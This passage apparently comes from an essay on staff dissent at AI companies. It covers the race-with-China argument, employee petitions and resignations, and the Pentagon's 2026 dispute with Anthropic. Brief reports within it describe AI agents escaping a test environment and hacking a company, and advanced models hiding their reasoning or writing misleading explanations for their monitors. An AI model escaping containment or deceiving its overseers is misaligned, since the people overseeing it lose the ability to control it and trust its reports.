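The Navy's 1984 evaluation of SUBSAFE is the best example of a safety programme that corrected itself before another submarine sank. It began more than a year before the *Challenger* accident, which made the work more urgent. Even so, the Navy relies on old disasters to keep people careful. In the annual training that Sullivan described, staff watch a film about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

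## The race argument and staff dissent at AI companies

James Webb did not mention the Soviet Union when he told senators in 1967 about the pressure of NASA's schedule. American officials are more direct about China when they argue against slowing down AI. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead.

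Many people who build the most advanced AI systems, at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also think they are in a race. They are well paid, hard to replace and free to resign, so they can object far more freely than the sailors at Port Chicago or the uranium miners could.

### How the argument works

The race argument has three premises, and the conclusion needs all of them.

1. A rival is close behind.
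2. The rival is less careful, or would use the technology for worse ends.
3. If one side slows down alone, the rival will not.
4. Therefore speed is the safer course.

A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose that everything depends on who first builds a very powerful AI system. For a company with one rival, the total risk of catastrophe is then

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the chance that the company wins the race, a is the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe, and b is the chance that the rival's system does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that q is 60 percent, a is 10 percent and b is 20 percent when the company races. If it slows down alone, a falls to 5 percent, but q falls to 20 percent.

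| Assumption | Total risk if the company races | Total risk if it slows down alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three premises hold | 14% | 17% |
| The rival is far behind (q is 90% when racing, 80% after slowing) | 11% | 8% |
| The rival is just as careful (b is 10%) | 10% | 9% |
| The rival slows down a little too (b falls to 15%) | 14% | 13% |

In the first row, all the premises hold, and an engineer who wins a delay makes everyone less safe. The loss from delay (D) is greater than the loss averted (L) in the speaking-up rule, so a conscientious engineer who believes the premises has a reason to keep quiet about a real hazard. Each of the other rows drops one premise, which makes slowing down the safer choice.

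If both sides agree to slow down, q stays at 60 percent, both risks halve, and the total risk is only 7 percent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes an industry in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat.

The formula includes only accidents. People who fear China often worry more about what its government would deliberately do with a system that worked perfectly, and adding that danger would raise b.

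### China and the American competitors

The rival in the race argument may be China or another American company, and the options for slowing the race depend on which it is. Congress could slow every American company by passing a law, but slowing Chinese companies as well would take an agreement between governments. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that coordination among American companies was feasible and might even be straightforward. He thought an arms race with China was the much larger threat. Some of his peers worried that antitrust law would hinder coordination even among American companies.

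Each American company can also tell its staff that its American competitors are less responsible, but these claims can't all be true. A competitor in the same city threatens a company's revenue and share price as well as the world's safety, so an executive who cites China may be feeling pressure from local competitors.

### The critics, and the people who fear China more

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) warned about race rhetoric nearly five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It considered the risks of an actual race separately from the risks of describing AI development as one, and suggested that a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. This was a forecast, because there was little to observe in 2018.

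By 2025 critics of the race argument could point to examples of its use. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It also describes a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the proposal said America would otherwise lose to China. The paper's main objection is that leads do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

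Both sides can use that figure. A small gap supports the premise that China is close. But it also means that a company that skips a safety test to gain two months may soon lose its advantage, while any fault the test would have caught will remain.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards, especially for military systems. They point to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr helped invent formal risk analysis and proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people. He also thought engineers should measure the risk and leave society to decide how much to accept.

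Starr's account is a good counterexample to the idea that a race makes strict standards impossible. But he was writing about power stations, and uranium miners in the same period worked without any federal limit on radon.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that racing leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy. They also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has let the American firm Nvidia ship some of its advanced chips to China, which would be odd in a race for survival. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded in a later work that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much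 of the lobbying comes from technology companies, whose behaviour resembles that of the high-ranking players in Barclay and Benard's experiments, who paid to exaggerate a threat.

This evidence covers only what China does and says in public, a limit that Rendall and his co-authors partly acknowledge. A country can also be close behind without trying to win, but it may start trying if it hears often enough that it is in a race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry from a group of British essayists.

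Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite case in 2024, arguing that the United States should compete fiercely for a healthy lead. The United States could then "cash in" part of that lead to get safety right, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might become permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable but reply that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator, that China might go to war to prevent such a monopoly, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in giving up part of a lead for safety.

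Aschenbrenner's plan works only if someone decides when to use the lead over China to slow down, and a company's staff are best placed to notice when that moment has come. If the company has taught them that every delay helps China, they might not say so.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an Anthropic statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison that authoritarian governments might build models "more powerful than those built by the US", yet he also signed a petition for tools to slow AI down. These positions are compatible if the slowdown includes China. Amodei also wanted action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too, at least somewhat. That would weaken the premise that slowing down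 unilaterally achieves nothing.

### DeepSeek and Steven Adler

The perceived threat from China rose suddenly in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to have matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. This alarmed American investors. Nolan (2025) reports in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

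Altman's remark is direct evidence that a Chinese rival changed an American company's schedule. It is weaker evidence that the rival's progress affected safety, because a company can release a finished product early without dropping any tests, and Altman did not say what, if anything, OpenAI would leave out.

On the same day, Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI, where he had led safety work on product launches. He called the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, "a very risky gamble". He wrote that the industry was stuck in a "really bad equilibrium" because even if one company wanted to be responsible, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster.

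Adler left late in 2024, weeks before the news about DeepSeek, so his departure was not a response to it. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, had left earlier that year, complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint did not mention China. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, said that August that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left.

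A better test would be to compare the number of safety objections raised inside OpenAI before and after DeepSeek's success, but no such count is public. The episode therefore shows that the threat sped up the work, but not whether staff raised fewer objections.

Adler also accepted one premise of the argument, that no company could escape the race by being careful on its own, but he concluded that companies should be candid about the regulation they needed. People who hold this belief can therefore either stay and work faster or leave and call for regulation.

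### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, staff from several AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduces its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

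The petition's signers write that AI could create a dramatically better future, but not that it certainly will. Leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they do, AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it, so society may need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of the most advanced AI development.

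The AI workers did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first-day count of signers, which passed 1,200 the next day and later reached 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. The table shows Andrew Trask's early count by company, as quoted by thezvi. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so they are approximate and include many people who do no research.

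| Company | Signers | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Many employees may not have seen the petition by then, so the low shares do not mean that everyone else disagreed or was afraid. The ranking of the companies by share is more informative. Staff at Anthropic, which presents itself as the most worried about AI, signed at about three times the rate of staff at OpenAI.

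However, the petition is weaker evidence of dissent than the number of signatures suggests, because the signers had their employers' support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Signing a statement that the chief executive has also signed carries little risk. In the speaking-up rule, C (what the speaker stands to lose) was close to zero at Anthropic and low at OpenAI. By contrast, Szilard's 1945 petition drew 70 signatures in Chicago while General Groves was looking for grounds to charge Szilard with espionage.

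The companies also gave up little by supporting the petition, since it put no duty on them. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, pointed out that OpenAI was trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. A company can sincerely want an international agreement and still oppose an audit next year, which would bind it sooner.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the petition was too soft. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, officials would close it immediately. thezvi agreed that the wording understated the danger, but defended it as necessary to get so many people to sign. People who expected a catastrophe signed a milder sentence so that colleagues who merely thought one possible could sign it too, which is a form of self-censorship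 unrelated to fear of punishment.

### What the signers said about the race

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signers from the first day, includes public comments from seventy of them. Many accept that nobody can stop alone. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and said that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. His colleague Dylan Moore went further and wanted the United States to keep its edge and "avoid slowing development while competitors continue to advance".

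A few described how competition affected safety work. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that it "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", though he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt as though competition forced every company to minimise its work on catastrophic risks. Neither gave an example, so their comments are evidence of what staff believe, not that anyone skipped a particular test. But both men published these opinions about their own industry under their own names, which nobody at Oak Ridge or Port Chicago could have done in wartime.

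The comments also show that some signers did not see China as an obstacle. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had indicated it wanted to collaborate on safety and that the United States should work with it. Jeff Klingner, also at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in each country knew that people in the other also wanted to slow down. If he is right, each public comment slightly weakens the belief that the other country will never stop.

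### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One of the signers, Jacob Coxon, resigned six weeks later. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In his resignation post, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no other company would be as responsible.

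Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead.

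The first statement is evidence against the claim that the race was already overriding safety at Anthropic. Coxon had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and an example of a skipped test would have strengthened his case. Still, four months is a short time, and a researcher who trains models may not see every safety decision.

Coxon's remark about paranoia supports the claim more directly than anything else an AI employee has said on the record. He described colleagues overestimating a rival and using the rival as a reason to continue. But he hedged the remark with "sometimes" and "maybe", put OpenAI before China, and did not say that anyone had used the argument to stop him from speaking. He also objected partly to the purpose of the work, since he did not want anyone to race towards superintelligence.

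Two senior colleagues publicly backed him while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones.

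If Marks is right about seniority, Anthropic's leaders know the objection and largely share it. At NASA in 1967, by contrast, Webb apparently did not know about the critical Phillips report. Anthropic's leaders carry on because they believe the race argument, so telling them more about the danger may not change what they do.

### Shares, names and the people who have left

Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, so even a small stake could be worth a great deal. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned shares in OpenAI and could lose money if investors took his attack on both companies seriously, which makes the attack more credible.

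Shares can discourage dissent at two stages. An employee who resigns or is dismissed loses any unvested shares. Once the shares vest, the employee can leave with them, but a public warning may still reduce their value. Both effects raise C and would exist even if China had no AI industry, so it is hard to tell whether an employee stays quiet because of competition with China or because of personal finances.

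The share of signers who stay anonymous is a rough measure of how risky people think it is to speak. On the petition's first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers, or 24 percent, withheld their names, even though the request was mild. Some may have feared their managers, while others may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers or had personal reasons, and the list does not show which. Most signers gave their names, which would be surprising if fear of retaliation were widespread, though they might have been more careful about criticising a particular decision by their own company.

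Departures also make the remaining staff a poor sample. If nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left by August 2024, fewer worried people remained to object in 2025, so objections could have fallen without anyone being silenced. Some of those who left kept working in the field, including Leike, who moved to Anthropic and signed the petition there.

The people who stay also need a reason to stay, and the race argument is one of the few available to someone who believes AI might kill everyone. So a survey of current employees would probably find that most of them accept the argument, even if it had never changed anyone's mind.

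### The accounts of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), published on 24 November 2026, described the views of more than two dozen unnamed people who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be safely released. In tests, they said, the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain, and some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

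Some staff thought the problem was fixable, others wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others said the companies should stop training new ones. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

These employees feared disregard, in the sense used for Port Chicago and the uranium mines. They argued openly with colleagues, so they were not censoring themselves, at least inside the companies. They were more careful with the press, and none of them gave their name. OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers the month before, which may have made people there more cautious. The employees also named profit as the danger, and an executive who puts profit first can disregard safety objections even without a foreign rival.

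An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson gave one example, a delay in the early training of a recent model for more security work.

Anthropic's reply gives a reason for rejecting one of the proposals, so the company did not simply ignore that proposal. A model that can break out of a test environment is dangerous before anyone releases it. Neither reply met the more radical demand to stop training. Because the sources were anonymous and Mills did not say how many worked at each company, outsiders cannot judge how common their views were.

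### Louder dissent, and what it asks for

Staff at AI companies have objected more openly as the race has intensified. In 2024 and early 2025, the best-known critics were former employees. By September 2026, more than a thousand employees had signed a petition, and senior researchers were saying under their own names that their work might kill everyone. This would be unlikely if talk of a race simply silenced people.

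The increase does not prove that the race had no effect, because the danger grew at the same time. After AI agents had hacked into a real company, L was higher for anyone who worried about them, and far more people would have spoken up with or without a rival. The companies had also hired many more people. Dissent might have increased even more without the race, but there is no AI industry without a race to compare this one with.

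The race argument has more clearly affected what the dissenters ask for. An objection to a specific model would go to a manager, who could delay the model. In their petition, more than a thousand AI workers asked Washington for tools that might allow a slowdown later, and asked nothing of their own employers. This makes sense for someone who thinks D is high if one company slows down and low if they all do.

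The signers could instead have asked the companies to agree among themselves on how to pace their work. American state lawmakers did this in September 2026, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) that called on the companies to agree at once on a shared framework. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had signed the petition but also wanted companies to start designing such arrangements before the government got involved. An agreement among American companies would restrain the rival that Coxon's colleagues seemed to fear most, though it would not restrain China.

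Sending the request to Washington also exposes it to the same argument at a higher level. The companies say they cannot slow down without the government, and Bessent says the government cannot slow down without China. Each may be right about its own position, but the response to a safety objection that the companies refer to the government then depends on what China does.

Events in 2026 suggest that both exaggerated. Nolan reported in July that the Trump administration, despite its talk of the race, had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay another. By September OpenAI and Anthropic had each taken steps to pause some training while they investigated what their models had done. These interruptions were short, and OpenAI began training a more powerful model on 28 August, so they do not show that a company could stop for a year and survive. But a safety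 engineer who asks for a two-week pause is asking for much less, and people often use the race argument as if the two requests were the same.

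## The Pentagon's demands and staff objections in 2026

AI companies also sell to the American military, so their staff can face national security demands from a customer as well as pressure to hurry. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use of Claude, its main AI model. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

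Both limits had always been in the department's terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With those terms in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so Anthropic was not refusing to help the military.

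Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's demands. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

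Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he made the designation formal on 3 March.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He thought that authority belonged to the president and the people who elected him. Someone can agree with him about who should make these decisions and still doubt that Claude should control a weapon.

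Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a more practical reason in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He mentioned that someone at Anthropic had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links that exchange to press reports about the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

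Some of the government's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Two days after his memo, Michael e-mailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic also cannot reach or change a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests each new model before using it. But the fear was not absurd, because the military will eventually need newer versions of Claude, which Anthropic trains.

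Hegseth tried to treat an objector as an enemy, as Groves had done with Szilard. Congress had created a power in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and Hegseth used it against an American company. The department's own instructions had described the saboteurs as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

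| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 law on military systems | 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | "Manipulation" of a product by anyone, whatever the motive (the majority's reading) |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
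| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |

The courts disagreed about whether this was retaliation for speaking. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that it had gone much further to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) viewed the department as a customer protecting itself. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

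There is evidence for both readings. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's reading, because he demanded a contract term, not silence. Michael's memo supports Lin's, because it lists the company's statements to the press among the reasons its "risk level escalated". The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, worried that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

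War also affected how closely the judges were willing to examine the designation. In April the appeals court refused to suspend it while considering the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

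Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court, which had not yet decided, would probably agree. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was already close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

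Other companies could see the financial risk of refusing the Pentagon. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred worried business customers had contacted it. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a public court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. They warned Lin that the penalties would "chill open deliberation" about the technology, though the penalties had not silenced them.

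### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had helped recruit Dean and several other signers. He has since published a long account of his attempt to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. The attempt began in January 2026 as a protest against Google's sales to the Department of Homeland Security, after federal officers shot and killed people during immigration operations. He emailed three top Google executives about those sales and got no reply.

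In late February, Turner responded to the Pentagon's demands by writing in an internal discussion channel that Google should stand by Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues marked the post with a heart. He then wrote a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed Anthropic's two red lines, and about 250 employees signed within a day or two. Many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of foreigners as well as Americans, but to improve their chances they mentioned foreigners only in a footnote, not in the request. Turner later regretted asking for so little.

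Senior managers assured him that Google's leaders would never sign an "all lawful use" contract. He did not believe them and spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. It had two main rules.

- **Weapons:** Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack. Defences against incoming missiles would be exempt.
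- **Profiling:** Google's AI would not turn bulk data into reports on individuals whom nobody was already investigating.

The chief scientist would appoint a panel of seven senior staff to advise on military contracts. Two of the seats would go to Google's cloud division, which wanted the sales. The panel could delay a contract by at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose that they had. The panel would have much less power than a safety engineer in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, who can keep a submarine in port.

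Turner presented the proposal to Dean over lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the panel, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to members of their team, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. The senior staff did not answer his last message.

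In late April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. Within days, news came out that Google had signed a classified contract for "any lawful government purpose". Turner learned of it from a group chat and resigned. He knew of only one other person who left over the contract, a director of Android security.

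The New York Times also reported the petition and said the court brief had made some Pentagon officials warier of relying on Google. Turner is the only source for the managers' assurances, the lunch and the fate of his proposal. He chose not to quote private conversations and warned readers to discount his summaries of them for that reason.

### Google's answer

Google defended the contract by saying that access to its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. This defense does not explain what happened to Turner's proposal. Press reports described a clause saying that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions, and Turner reads the clause as an unenforceable wish.

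Hassabis had defended military work in general a year before the contract, in an interview TIME published in April 2025. He said the world had become more dangerous, nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and Google therefore had to work with governments. In his view, Google's principles had not changed, because it still required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms. That is hard to accept, because Google's 2018 principles had listed weapons among the things it would not build, and Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 announcement that dropped the list.

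One case suggests that internal objections could still stop a project. Bloomberg reported that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. Such a review works only if Google knows how the customer will use its technology, and a contract for any lawful purpose does not require the customer to disclose that.

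### Caitlin Kalinowski and OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced a classified contract with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. It said the contract protected the same red lines, though some outside lawyers found wide loopholes in the wording. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his verdict warrants caution. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon conceded the company had rushed the announcement and said it would strengthen the wording on domestic surveillance.

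Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in early March. She accepted that AI had an important role in national security, but objected that the company had announced the agreement before defining its safeguards. She also said that surveillance without a judge's approval and killing without a human decision had needed more thought. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it would keep discussing the subject with employees.

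OpenAI therefore answered her on the substance, but she objected mainly to how the company had made the decision, and later amendments could not change that.

### Unreliable weapons and unwanted ones

Anthropic defended its two limits with different kinds of argument. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, a safety objection that a better model could remove. On surveillance, he warned that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended, which engineers could also fix. But he also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated. This problem gets worse as the model improves. Anthropic added that giving up the limits would contradict its values, an objection that no test result could settle.

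Hegseth's standard of lawful use addressed the objection about authority better than the one about reliability, because a weapon can be lawful to deploy and still fail in ways its makers did not foresee. The department evaluates models itself, so it had not simply ignored this risk. It had decided that its own staff would judge the risk, without giving suppliers a veto.

Turner objected mainly to the purpose of the work, since he thought it wrong to build such weapons or profile dissidents. He also made a safety objection that would apply even if every military use were wise. Developers look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google's staff cannot read that reasoning on an isolated military network, and Turner doubted that the military had people trained to do it. The reported terms do little to reassure him, because they require Google to help adjust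 its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

### Heard and set aside

Turner and his colleagues had the chance to speak. He posted to hundreds of co-workers, wrote to his chief executive and signed a brief against the government, and he describes no punishment for any of it. The petition's footnote is a small case of self-censorship, but the signers were trying to win and seem to have been little influenced by fear. In the speaking-up rule, C was low for them, and p turned out to be low too.

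If Turner's account is right, what happened at Google is better described as disregard than as blocking. Hassabis saw the proposal and asked for an evaluation, but Turner never received one. The policy staff may never have reported back to Hassabis, which would make this blocking. Turner could not tell which had happened, just as the Chicago scientists in 1945 could not tell whether anyone had read the Franck Report. Google did answer the general objection to military work, but it gave Turner no reason for rejecting his two rules.

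Anthropic's own case is different because the company was objecting and the government had power over it. The government answered Anthropic's objections in three months of e-mails and a meeting with Hegseth, then imposed a penalty, which was retaliation if Lin is right.

### What had changed since Project Maven

Google's staff had won a similar dispute in 2018. The company had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published the principles that ruled out weapons. The staff had objected to the purpose of the work, which Widder and colleagues found to be the hardest kind of objection to resolve, yet they succeeded where a milder request in 2026 failed.

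The threat from China is one possible explanation. Google referred to a global competition for AI leadership in its February 2025 announcement, and Hassabis gave the state of the world as his reason in the TIME interview two months later. The announcement came about a week after the alarm over DeepSeek, though a company probably needs longer than that to rewrite its principles. But China was also a rival in 2018, when the Pentagon's supporters made much the same argument against the Maven protest and lost.

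Pressure from the government was stronger in 2026. In January Hegseth ordered his department to put the "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Google was also fighting antitrust cases brought by the same government. But the punishment of Anthropic cannot have started Google's change of course, because by 26 February, the day before Trump's order, there were already reports that Google had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and was close to a classified deal. The punishment may still have made the change harder to reverse.

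Staff had less collective power than in 2018. Google had roughly doubled in size, yet the letter to Pichai drew less than a sixth as many signatures as the Maven letter. In 2024 the company had dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over a contract with Israel, so open protest looked riskier. A few top researchers probably had more power than ever, because rivals would have hired them at once. Turner's plan depended on that power, since he thought Dean could stop the contract by threatening to leave. There is no public sign that Dean or anyone of similar standing made that threat.

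Commercial interest points the same way. Maven was a small contract, but by 2026 the military was a major customer for AI, and Google's competitors were willing to sign. Michael later presented agreements with eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, as a reply to Anthropic. Pentagon officials also remembered that Google had backed out in 2018 and worried that it might do so again. Google's reputation for listening to its staff had become a disadvantage in winning contracts, so its managers had a reason to show that the protests would not matter this time.

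These explanations overlap, and there is not enough public evidence to separate them fully. The order of events suggests that Google was moving towards military work well before the crisis of February 2026, partly because of money and a changed view of the world. The government's threats then gave Google more to lose by stopping.

### Shyam Sankar's case against the protests

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, thinks the protesters are making the world more dangerous. Palantir sells software to the military and became a leading Maven contractor after Google left. Sankar argues that technical brilliance gives engineers no special political wisdom, and that limiting AI in America "simply gives an advantage to actual tyrants", by whom he means the Chinese Communist Party. He compares the protesters to people who opposed American nuclear weapons early in the Cold War and, in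 his view, weakened the country while millions lived under Soviet rule.

Palantir gains when the military can use AI models without a supplier's restrictions, and it was the contractor that Anthropic had reportedly questioned about the Maduro operation. Those interests are a reason to check Sankar's argument, but they don't refute it. His strongest point is about political authority. Nobody elected Turner or Amodei, and it would be a problem for a democracy if suppliers decided how its army fights. But when a supplier declines to sell something, the government is still free to buy it elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

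Sankar's point about China depends on how much harm the limits would do. Anthropic already allowed most military uses, and Turner's panel could have delayed a contract by ten days. In the speaking-up rule, D was small for these requests unless autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would decide the contest with China. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former national security officials backed Anthropic. They urged the appeals court to rehear the case, partly because they thought Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI.

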